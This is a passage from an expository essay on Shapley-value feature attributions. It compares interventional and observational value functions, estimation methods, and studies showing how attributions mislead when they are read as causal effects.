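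Each method's score was the squared gap between the full prediction and the method's estimate from partial information. The score cannot reach zero, because a few features rarely determine the prediction. On the drug survey, the lowest achievable score was 0.0436. The direct network scored 0.0441, the generator 0.0536 and interventional splicing 0.0634. The direct network also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generator.

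Yeh and colleagues proved that, in the direct approach, a network that fits its training examples as closely as possible reproduces the average over exactly matching rows, which gives every feature equal credit when all the values are unique. Frye and colleagues tuned their networks on held-out data, which presumably kept them from fitting that closely. It is still a weakness of the approach that fitting the training data more closely eventually makes the estimate worse.

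### Tabular foundation models

Separate regressions for each coalition tend to be more accurate than one network for all of them, but training a deep network thousands of times takes too long. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* avoids the repeated training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and predicts one of its columns without further training, so the same network works for every coalition.

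The paper compares TabPFN with earlier methods on real data, using the score that Frye and colleagues introduced. Lower scores are better, and they can be compared only within a row. All results in the TabPFN column come from the same version, which handles each coalition as a separate prediction task.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Features treated as independent | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
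|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 features | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

On the abalone data, TabPFN beat the previous best method by 3.3% and cut the running time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the old method ran on a CPU and TabPFN on a GPU. On census data with 14 features, and so 16,384 coalitions, TabPFN came close to the tree-based methods. It took three days to produce explanations for 162 people, compared with 35 days for the slower approach. A lighter setting took about 11 hours and scored nearly the same.

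The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse where it loses, but on the wine data its score was nearly double that of the best method. Other versions of TabPFN scored 0.142 to 0.145, about the same as treating the features as independent. The explained model was a random forest, whose output moves in steps, and tree-based regression imitates steps much better. So the best estimator depends on the model as well as the data, and an analyst who picks one by default may get estimates far from the target without any warning.

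### Uncertainty, and the list of features

Most software reports observational attributions as single numbers. Gnasso derived confidence intervals for a global version, which measures how much a feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output, averaged over coalitions and cases. In simulations with five independent features and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

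When two features had a correlation of 0.9, however, their intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not help. The intervals also contained it too rarely, 80% and 88% of the time, when the simulated features depended on each other mostly at low values and the estimator assumed a Gaussian copula. This is a problem for the observational side because strong correlation makes the two definitions differ, so the estimates are least reliable where the choice matters most. An auditor who finds a small credit for sex and suspects a proxy would need to know whether the credit is larger than the error in estimating it.

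Even exact observational values depend on which features the analyst lists, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's rare-case example. Gnasso considers the model $f = 2x_1 + x_3$, with an unused feature $x_2$ that correlates with $x_1$ at 0.8. The exact observational importances are 2.72 for $x_1$, 1.28 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$. Removing $x_2$ from the list raises the importance of $x_1$ to 4, though the model and the population stay the same. Under the interventional rule, the importances of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 4 and 1 whether or not $x_2$ is listed, and $x_2$ gets 0 when it is. An organisation could make income look unimportant in its model by adding columns that nearly duplicate it, because the observational rule splits the credit among the copies.

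The usual remedy is to group correlated features. Gnasso recommends one joint importance for features that correlate at around 0.9 or more. Aas and colleagues cluster features by rank correlation and add up the attributions in each cluster, which reduced the 28 mortgage features to 12 groups. In Gnasso's example, the sum for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 4, as it was for $x_1$ alone. But a grouped attribution doesn't show which feature in the group mattered, and that may be what someone investigating proxies wants to know.

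### Is extrapolation only a practical fault?

Rozenfeld attributes the problems with interventional values to sparse data and to models that extrapolate badly. This is a fair reply for sparse regions. A lender that has seen few highly educated people on low incomes can collect more such cases, and the model's outputs for them will improve. But no amount of data collection will produce a 14-year-old with a driving licence. There is no right prediction for that input, so a better model cannot come closer to one, and even an exact interventional calculation averages over such inputs.

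A defender of interventional values can accept this and say that the question was only ever what the program returns when someone overwrites its inputs. The program does return a number for the 14-year-old, and the average includes that number correctly. On this reading, extrapolation isn't even a practical fault. But the explanation then covers behaviour no customer will ever meet, and two models that agree on every possible customer can have different explanations. A software tester might want such an explanation, since people do enter impossible values into forms, but a customer who wants to know why the insurer charges so much probably doesn't.

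The disagreement is partly about whether to explain the function on every input it accepts or its behaviour on cases that occur. Because that choice is conceptual, Rozenfeld's division, which assigns a fault of principle to one side and a fault of practice to the other, doesn't hold. Gnasso similarly argues that the two rules estimate different quantities, and that extrapolation becomes a real problem when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. Observational values also have practical faults, as the estimation results show, and a badly estimated conditional average may be further from its target than an interventional average is from its own.

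### Keeping interventions realistic

Yeh and colleagues keep the interventional rule but multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that impossible or unlikely inputs count for little. They show that the resulting value function is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms they consider reasonable for respecting both the model and the data.

The difficulty is that the game now explains the product of the model and the density. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a counterexample. Take two independent standard normal features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, which depends only on the first. The density is proportional to $\exp(-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2)$, so the product is proportional to $\exp(-x_2^2/2)$, which does not depend on $x_1$. The first feature therefore gets zero credit when the baselines come from the data, even though it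 is the only feature the model uses.

The alternative in that paper, ManifoldShap, makes the same draws as the interventional rule and discards those that fall outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs decides which draws to keep. The model's behaviour outside $\mathcal{Z}$ then has no effect on the attributions. Unlike the observational rule, this rule doesn't require a separate conditional distribution for each coalition.

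The lending example shows the drawback of the compromise, which again gives credit to the unused feature. Assume income and education are jointly normal, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the smallest region that holds 95% of applicants. With education set to 1, incomes between about −0.54 and 2.14 fall inside it. Drawing income from the whole population and keeping only that range gives an average score of 0.44, where the interventional rule gives 0 and the observational rule 0.8. Education therefore gets ½ × 0.44 = 0.22, and income gets 0.78. Education's share is above 0 because discarding the unrealistic incomes brings back some of the correlation. Widening the region to 99.9% of applicants lowers that share to about 0.09, and with no restriction it returns to 0.

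The paper's simulation used nearly the same set-up, with two features correlated at 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first. Across 500 points, the unused feature got the larger attribution for none under the interventional rule, 4% under ManifoldShap, about 20% under a version of the density-weighted rule, and more than 30% under the observational rule. A smaller region protects better against strange inputs but moves the attributions further from the interventional ones, and the data don't determine how small it should be. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the value function with every attribution. Researchers using ManifoldShap would have to report the region too, since 0.22 and 0.09 are both correct attributions for the same applicant and score.

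## The case for letting the purpose decide

Janzing and colleagues recommend one value function for general use, and Frye and colleagues recommend another. Chen and colleagues think neither is right in general. An applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm wants to know about that algorithm, so Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values, which they call "true to the model". A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a drug's success cares little about that model, since many others would fit the data equally well. In that case they recommend observational values, which they call "true to the data".

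They support this with three demonstrations on linear models. To compute observational values, they assume that the features are jointly normal. They arrange the calculation so that its slow part, a sum over subsets of features, depends on how the features correlate and not on the person. The software does that part once and can then explain each further person quickly.

### A feature the model never saw

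The first demonstration uses health data on 25,535 people who took part in a US national survey between 1999 and 2014. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Given one person who died and one who did not, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time.

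Body mass index therefore gets an interventional value of zero. With the four model features as players, the observational values are similar to the interventional ones. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index as a fifth player, it received credit and the other four features received less.

This shows on real data what the lending example showed with education. It doesn't favour either rule, because the set-up doesn't specify what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues suggest using the credit to look for proxies, but concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find them.

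### The loan test

The second demonstration does have a purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once under the interventional rule and once under the observational rule. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the model's log odds of default after each change. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. They reasoned that a better explanation would make the log odds fall faster. The interventional ranking lowered them far more than the observational one.

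The interventional ranking could not have lost. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean $\mu_i$ changes them by $-\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. That is the feature's interventional value with the sign reversed. If $K$ is the set of features changed so far, the total change is

$$-\sum_{i \in K} \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i) = -\sum_{i \in K} \phi_i$$

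where $\phi_i$ is the interventional value. No set of five features can lower the log odds more than the five with the largest interventional values, and the same goes for any other number. As long as the ranking starts with the features that raise the risk most, the observational rule can at best tie.

The experiment measures how much an applicant loses by following the observational ranking, and the loss can be total. In the lending example, suppose an applicant is 0.2 standard deviations below average on income and 2 below on education. The interventional values are −0.2 for income and 0 for education, while the observational values are +0.6 and −0.8. An applicant who trusted the observational values would start by correcting the education field, which does nothing, and would leave income alone because it seems to be helping.

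Tests of this kind are also common outside lending. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a similar one for language models, which deletes words in order of their attributions and measures the effect on the output. If the test scores the change in the predicted probability, a method called Value Zeroing is the theoretical upper bound, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. A test that overwrites inputs will favour attributions based on the same kind of overwriting.

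The loan test is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form count against them. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, since an applicant can ask for a smaller loan but cannot change their age to the average.

### The gene test

For the biological case, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the patients' response to a drug so that they would know which genes caused it. The response was the summed activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus random noise. They then fitted a Lasso model to predict the response, computed both kinds of Shapley value for many patients, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. At each position in the ranking, the observational list contained more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional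 list. Both did better than a random order, in which one gene in 25 would be causal on average.

This is a fairer test than the loan one, because the 40 genes come from the simulation and not from either definition of a Shapley value. But the result depends heavily on the Lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients and tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the other coefficients to zero. If it keeps the wrong gene, the real cause gets an interventional value of zero and falls to the bottom of the list. The observational rule moves the real cause up the list by giving it a share of the kept gene's credit.

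Suppose two standardised, jointly normal genes correlate at 0.8 and the model uses only the first, with a coefficient of 1. Averaged over patients, the sizes of the attributions are:

| | Gene in the model | Gene left out |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.80 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.58 | 0.32 |

These figures are the same whichever of the two genes affects the drug response, because the calculation uses only the model and the correlation, so the observational rule doesn't identify the cause. It protects against the Lasso having selected the wrong gene, but if the Lasso selected the right one, the rule moves a correlated gene with no effect up the list. A laboratory that has the budget to test many candidates may well want that protection, since missing a cause could be worse than testing an extra gene.

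"True to the data" therefore means true only to the correlations in the data, although Chen and colleagues suggest more when they refer to the true data-generating process. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares both rules with a causal one on a simulated salary example and concludes that neither captures how the data arose.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an Elastic Net, which biologists use more often for this task. It adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients to the Lasso penalty. If two genes carry the same information and their coefficients must add up to 1, the Lasso penalty is the same for 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½. The squares add up to 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second, so the Elastic Net splits the weight between the genes. Interventional values for the Elastic Net recovered more of the causal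 genes than those for the Lasso, and did about as well as observational values for the Lasso. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

This weakens the rule that discovery calls for observational values, because the biologist can keep the same value function and change the model instead. In a linear model whose genes are on a common scale, ranking genes by average interventional value gives nearly the same order as ranking them by coefficient size, so the biologist hardly needs Shapley values. Chen and colleagues accept that the Elastic Net is more practical, and leave open what happens with non-linear models.

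Researchers still face the same choice with real patients, for whom nobody knows the causal genes. *Harnessing cutting-edge techniques to identify novel gene expression signatures* reports two sets of genes that predicted survival in leukaemia patients, including on a test set. A Lasso survival model selected three genes linked to lipid metabolism and RNA processing, and SHAP applied to a neural network selected ten linked to the cell's internal scaffolding. The ten-gene set predicted better, and the study attributes the difference in the genes' functions to how the algorithms work. Since both the model and the explanation method changed, the comparison can't separate their effects, and good prediction doesn't make either set causal.

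### Is having two answers a defect?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) drew a harsher conclusion from the same disagreement. They call the choice of value function a "catch-22" because one option requires conditional distributions that are hard to estimate and the other evaluates the model on inputs unlike the data. They advise against using Shapley values to measure feature importance except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

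One of their arguments concerns duplicate features. Sundararajan and Najmi and Gnasso gave examples in which listing an extra feature changes the observational credit, but in Gnasso's example adding up the credit of the correlated features fixed this. Kumar and colleagues show that this fix fails in general. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 and both equal 1 in this case. Each gets a credit of ½. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. By their formulas, A gets ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each, so together the copies get ⅓ instead of the ½ that B got alone. Treating B and C as a single player would restore the original split, but somebody has to decide to do that. If B is a protected attribute and C is its perfect stand-in, two fairness audits of the same function can produce different numbers.

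Kumar and colleagues' other mathematical objection applies even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average 0, every feature gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets ½. Yet raising the small input by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the large one by 0.1 increases it by 1%. They trace the problem to the additivity axiom, which suits models that are themselves sums but has no obvious justification for other models.

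Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show where this complaint holds. An additive model's output is a sum of terms, each of which can be any curve but depends on only one feature. They prove that each feature's interventional value in such a model is its own term minus the term's average, even if the features are correlated. Observational values generally have this property only if the features are independent. When they fitted an additive model to travel data and ran Kernel SHAP on it, the attributions fell almost exactly on the model's curve. An interaction, a term that depends on several features together, is split evenly among them, which is why the features in the product received equal shares. Their proof gives interventional values a non-causal justification, but only for additive models.

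Even an exact attribution may not serve the reader's purpose. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution and the average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the attribution is 2. This is the maximum score, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but someone hoping for a higher score might take the large positive attribution as a reason to increase $x$. The attribution measures how far the output is above its average, not the slope of the curve.

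They also list questions data scientists might have: whether somebody made an error processing a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, whether it is biased, and whether adding or dropping a feature would make it more accurate. They argue that Shapley values might prompt an investigation but don't directly answer any of these. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues too, because "explain the model" covers several of these questions and choosing the interventional rule doesn't settle them.

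Chen and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful in its proper context, so having two is not a critical flaw. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) add in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the ambiguity comes from correlation itself and affects many explanation methods besides Shapley values. Linear regression has it too, since models with different coefficients can be equally accurate when the features are correlated.

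That answers the objection that there are two value functions. It doesn't answer the objections about duplicates and interactions, which remain even if other methods share them. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe the purposes more cautiously than the 2020 paper did. They say observational values are for understanding a model's "informational dependencies" and interventional values are for understanding its "functional form". The first phrase doesn't imply anything about natural mechanisms, and it fits the gene test better.

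*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) is harsher than Kumar and colleagues. It gives functions for which the exact Shapley value is zero for a feature relevant to the prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one, and it predicts that Shapley values will mislead decision makers. How much this matters depends on whether the reader wanted relevance in that sense. Kumar and colleagues conclude by asking for methods that start from specific uses, which is close to what Chen and colleagues want. The two groups disagree about whether the uses that Shapley values serve are common or rare. Two favourable experiments on linear models, one with an outcome decided in advance, are weak evidence that these uses are common.

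### Naming the value function

The idea that the two rules suit different questions has spread. *DynSHAP* (2026), a paper on survival predictions, distinguishes what the model would predict if someone intervened on a feature from what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature value. But readers can tell which question an attribution answers only if the researcher says which rule produced it.

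Sarpong and Commey argue that "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined unless the value function is named. They credit Sundararajan and Najmi with the recommendation to name it, and make it the fourth item of a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Other items cover the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline data, the number of samples, and the known failures that might apply.

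Their worked example is a credit-risk model built from decision trees. In one paragraph, the report names the 14 columns that count as features, the 1,000 reference rows and the interventional rule, and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71. They suggest interventional values from TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of observational values where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. The checklist is a proposal that no professional body has adopted as a standard.

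The checklist's ninth item requires at least one measure of faithfulness, and the options include deletion tests, which overwrite inputs as the loan test does. An observational attribution may score badly on such a test because it has a different target. The checklist also places the value function among the details of the method, separate from the items that specify the question, but if Chen and colleagues are right, the value function is part of the question. None of the ten items covers what the reader will use the attribution for, so a lender could complete them all and still give interventional values to a regulator who is looking for a proxy.

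## Why a faithful attribution can be wrong about causes

Chen and colleagues divided the purposes of an explanation into understanding a model and understanding the data. A manager who asks why customers leave usually has a third purpose, to find out what changes would cause fewer of them to leave. An attribution can be exactly right about the model and still mislead this manager, because a model learns to use features that predict the outcome, whether or not they affect it.

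Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues worked through such a case with simulated data in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The article is part of SHAP's own documentation, and Lundberg co-wrote it.

### Discounts, advertising and reported bugs

One study simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so every true effect was known. It then trained a tree-based model to predict who would renew from eight features: the discount offered, advertising spending on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls, and the state of the regional economy. It withheld two other quantities that affect renewal, how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

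SHAP ranked discount, ad spending and reported bugs as the three most important features. Someone who read the attribution plots as showing causal effects would wrongly conclude that discounts drive customers away, that advertising keeps them, and that the company would benefit from more bug reports.

| Feature | Effect a reader would infer | True effect on renewal | Can causal estimation recover it? |
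|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Small increase | No |
| Ad spending | Raises renewal | None | Yes |
| Bugs reported | Raises renewal | None | No |
| Sales calls | Raises it somewhat | Raises it more | Yes, if the analysis leaves out what the calls affect |
| Economy | Raises renewal | Raises renewal | Yes, and the attributions already match |

The customer's need for the product is a hidden confounder for both discounts and bug reports. Customers who need the product more are more likely to renew. They also use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are more likely to report them. Sales staff save the big discounts for customers who seem least interested. In the simulation's code, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) directly adds 1.26 to the log odds of renewal, while going from no discount to the largest one adds only 0.175. A large discount is therefore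 mostly a sign of low need, and the model learned to treat it as one.

None of this matters if the company only wants to forecast revenue. Customers who report bugs do renew more often, and using that fact improves the forecast as long as customers and sales staff behave as before.

Ad spending has a different problem, because the data include all its confounders. The company spends more on heavy users and recent upgraders, and both groups renew more. The model could have predicted renewal directly from usage and upgrade date. But its training favoured simplicity, and ad spending summarises both in one column, so the model relied partly on that column, as the attributions correctly show.

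For ad spending, Dillon and colleagues could recover the truth with double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects from observational data. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of ad spending that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second model missed.

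Customers who got more advertising than their usage and upgrades would predict did not renew more than predicted (p = 0.85), as they should have if advertising worked. The same method estimated a large negative effect for discounts because it can only adjust for recorded confounders. To measure the effects of discounts and bug reports, the company would need an experiment, or an event that happened to distribute discounts roughly at random.

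The attribution for sales calls is wrong about their causal effect because of mediators, variables through which a cause has its effect. According to the coefficients in the code, each call adds 0.035 to the log odds directly, 0.105 by creating another interaction with the company, and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's sense of needing the product. The direct effect is only about an eighth of the total. When the model also has a column for interactions, much of the credit goes to that column, and the calls appear to have little effect.

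Dillon and colleagues say that removing the interactions column would fix this. In their graph, however, usage, discounts and bug reports all depend on need, which the calls increase, so removing that column would fix only part of the problem. Their code instead drops every feature except sales calls, and the attributions then agree better with the true effect. So an analyst should add a column if it is a confounder and remove it if it is a mediator, but the correlations alone do not show which it is.

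### Why changing the value function does not help

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example that is small enough to test both value functions on. Three independent causes, $A$, $B$ and $C$, add up to produce a target $T$ and also a bystander $S$:

$$T = A + B + C + \text{noise}, \qquad S = A + B + C + \text{noise}$$

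Each cause and each noise term has a variance of 4. $S$ has no effect on $T$, and $T$ has none on $S$.

In their game, a coalition's value is the share of the variance in $T$ explained by a linear regression on its members, fitted separately for each coalition. This is similar to the observational rule, averaged over cases. Each cause alone explains ¼ of the variance, and $S$ alone explains 9/16 because it contains all three causes. The Shapley values are 0.165 for each true cause and 0.255 for $S$, the bystander.

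The interventional rule seems to do better. Once $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known, $S$ adds nothing, so the best regression on all four features gives it a coefficient of zero and it gets no credit. But this works only because somebody measured all three causes. If nobody had recorded $C$, the best regression would be

$$\hat{T} = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 S$$

because subtracting $A$ and $B$ from $S$ leaves $C$ plus an equal amount of noise, and half of that remainder is the best guess at $C$. The interventional attributions are now half of each feature's value. $S$ varies twice as much as $A$, so its typical attribution is twice as large. The true effects are 1 for $A$ and 0 for $S$. In the game with refitted regressions, leaving out $C$ raises the credit for $S$ to 0.340, against 0.142 each for $A$ and $B$.

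Both rules average the output of a regression that is already the best possible for the recorded features. Neither has any information about $C$, so neither can distinguish the bystander from the causes. Kumar and colleagues similarly argued that attempts to repair Shapley-based importance create a need for causal reasoning.

Ma and Tourani also show that mediators can get too little credit. In a second example, a variable $C$ with four equally likely values largely determines two yes-or-no variables, $A$ and $B$, and only those two affect the target directly. Using all three variables raises the best predictor's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Of that 0.4 gain, $C$ gets 0.219, while $A$ and $B$ get 0.090 each. $C$ is a cause, but only an indirect one, so someone looking for the immediate causes would start in the wrong place. Ma and Tourani acknowledge that their examples are constructed, so the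 examples prove that such reversals can happen but not how often.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a tree-based classifier to predict denials in real US mortgage data, and SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal decomposition put the direct effect of race at 1.9 points and its effect through mediators, including debt-to-income ratio and credit score, at 6.1. SHAP had attributed the mediators' contributions to those variables rather than to race. The 1.9 and 6.1 depend on causal assumptions that the 0.8 does not require, but treating 0.8 as the whole influence of race on denials would also require very strong assumptions.

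### The breakfast that seems to protect against diabetes

In these cases a feature gets credit for something that really does go with the outcome. A feature can also get credit when it has no association with the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients whose doctor measures their blood glucose to test for diabetes. The patients were supposed to skip breakfast and did not. Their glucose reading $G$ is

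$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate they ate and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in their calculation. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they ate. From the equation, Martin and Haufe derive the best possible estimate of the probability of diabetes:

$$P(Y=1 \mid G, C) \approx \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109)\bigr)$$

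Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Two patients both have a glucose reading of 125. The first ate 20 units of carbohydrate, which account for 8 points of the reading. Readings for people who ate that much centre on 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so a reading of 125 strongly suggests diabetes, and the estimated probability of diabetes is about 96%. The second ate 100 units, which account for 40 points. Readings for people without diabetes who ate that much centre on 125, so the estimated probability is below 0.01%.

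Any good model must therefore lower its estimate as carbohydrate rises, for a given reading. If carbohydrate intake is normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the observational Shapley values, measured from the baseline of 0.150, are:

| Carbohydrate | Estimated probability | Credit to glucose | Credit to carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.955 | +0.364 | +0.441 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | −0.113 | −0.037 |

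The light breakfast gets a larger attribution than the glucose reading for the first patient's high estimate. The interventional attributions for carbohydrate have the same signs, because overwriting the carbohydrate field without changing the glucose field moves the output in the same direction. Both rules are faithful, but a reader who interpreted either causally would advise patients to eat a bigger breakfast.

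The mistake is to compare the two patients as if they were one patient after two breakfasts. If the second patient had eaten 20 units instead of 100, the reading would have been 93 instead of 125. The formula would still give the same estimate, because $G - 0.4\,C$ would not have changed.

Carbohydrate is a suppressor. It is unrelated to diabetes by itself, but it helps prediction by removing noise from the glucose reading. The two become associated only once the reading is known, and this association misleads the reader. It arises because glucose is a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes, and a collider's causes become associated among people with the same value of it. A high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes if carbohydrate explains it.

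The credit to glucose is also misleading because diabetes, the outcome being predicted, causes the high glucose reading. Lowering only the reading would leave the patient just as diabetic. Diagnosis usually works this way, since symptoms and test results are mostly effects of the disease. The attributions don't distinguish these effects from causes.

Colliders can also give a true cause an attribution with the wrong sign. In another simulation, Martin and Haufe made body mass index a cause of diabetes, so that going from 25 to 35 raises the risk from about 12% to 27%. Body mass index also directly raises blood glucose and average blood sugar, and the model uses both measurements as inputs. Considered alone, a high index gets positive credit. Added after the blood measurements, it gets negative credit because it can explain high blood sugar without diabetes. The negative terms outweigh the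 positive ones in the average, so a high body mass index appears to protect against diabetes. The equations are invented, but the same structure occurs wherever a risk factor also affects the test. Their proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, needs a causal graph.

### Sensible lists and strange ones

People often check a model by asking whether its most important features make sense to someone who knows the field. The two simulations show that this check is weak. Advertising looks like a reasonable cause of renewals, and Dillon and colleagues point out that the company could easily have discovered its mistake only after spending the money. Bug reports look absurd but are a legitimate predictor. The negative credit for breakfast also looks absurd, but it comes from the best model anyone could build with those two measurements.

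A list of medically sensible features can hide problems with a model. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, and the attribution gives most of the credit to a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect sepsis. A clinician would approve of the list, but the model might have learned little more than which patients the doctors were worried about, in which case it would be of little use for the patients nobody had worried about yet. Similarly, the mortgage model relies on credit score and debt-to-income ratio, which a lender ought to look at, but which are also among the mediators that carried most of the estimated effect of race.

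A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the outcome in its training data. Medical imaging models have relied on chest tubes and on the markers that portable X-ray machines leave on an image, instead of on signs of disease. Attribution maps seem useful for catching shortcuts because they can highlight such markers. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether highlighting distinguishes a shortcut from something harmless.

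One experiment used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. It appeared on half of each in the second version and on none in the third. Networks were trained on each version, and those trained on the first learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Given one dog and one cat, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time when the watermark was informative, but only 79% of the time when it was equally common on both animals.

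Five attribution methods, including a gradient-based relative of SHAP, then gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, and whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, the gradient-based SHAP method gave the watermark less importance, though the pictures looked the same.

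These methods are approximations applied to images, so the result does not automatically carry over to exact Shapley values on a table of fifteen columns. But people often take a highlighted watermark as evidence that the model relies on it, and the result undermines that inference because these methods would have highlighted the watermark even if the model did not rely on it.

### Business research that read attributions as effects

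Many published studies make the manager's mistake. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the reviewers settled any disagreements. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers.

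They found that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. One paper used SHAP values to conclude which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used them to say what satisfies hotel guests and what managers should do about it. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies a little over half among the rest. Almost all the papers (97.8%) ranked features by importance, which is legitimate if the ranking is about the model.

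Wang and colleagues then tested how inaccurate such readings are. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the strength of their correlations, and the number of curved terms and interactions. For each dataset they searched over several types of model, kept the best one and explained it. They scored the explanations on whether a feature's attribution moved in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changed, and whether the ranking of features matched the ranking from SHAP values computed on the true formula.

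On average, SHAP did well on both. But in the worst datasets the rank correlation with the true ordering fell to about 0.5, even though the models had been chosen for accuracy. Correlation among the features harmed SHAP's performance most, because it lets quite different models predict about equally well. The ten best models for one dataset were all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, yet the same feature ranked first in one and eleventh out of twenty in another.

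They suggest treating disagreement between models about the ranking of features as a warning sign. The more the ten best models agreed on the ranking, the closer it was to the truth (a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP). Agreement on predictions was almost useless as a guide, with a correlation of 0.09.

The simulations are easier than real data because the recorded features generate the outcome. No hidden need for the product affects the outcome, and no feature is an effect of it, so the errors come from models that learned the wrong formula. This also limits the use of disagreement between models as a warning sign, since models can agree and all be wrong about causes. In the subscription data, many good models would presumably agree that customers who report bugs tend to renew. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them, which seems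 right for both kinds of error.

### When a model's response is a causal effect

In the subscription example, the attribution for the regional economy matched its causal effect because nothing else in the simulation affected the economy and the economy affected only renewal. Changing it in the model therefore had the same effect as changing it in the world. Features like this are rare unless an experiment has assigned their values at random.

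Weaker conditions are enough if the model is very good. Janzing and colleagues' formula for the effect of setting one variable by hand averages the expected outcome over the usual distribution of the others. The interventional value function does the same with the model's output. For a single known feature,

$$v(\{i\}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_i, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i)\bigr]$$

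where $Y$ is now the real outcome and $do$ refers to a change in the person rather than in the input field. The second equality holds if:

- the model gives the true average outcome for every combination of features, including the unusual combinations that the averaging creates;
- no unrecorded variable affects two or more of the recorded ones, including the outcome;
- no feature, including feature $i$ itself, is an effect of the outcome, and none of the other features is an effect of feature $i$.

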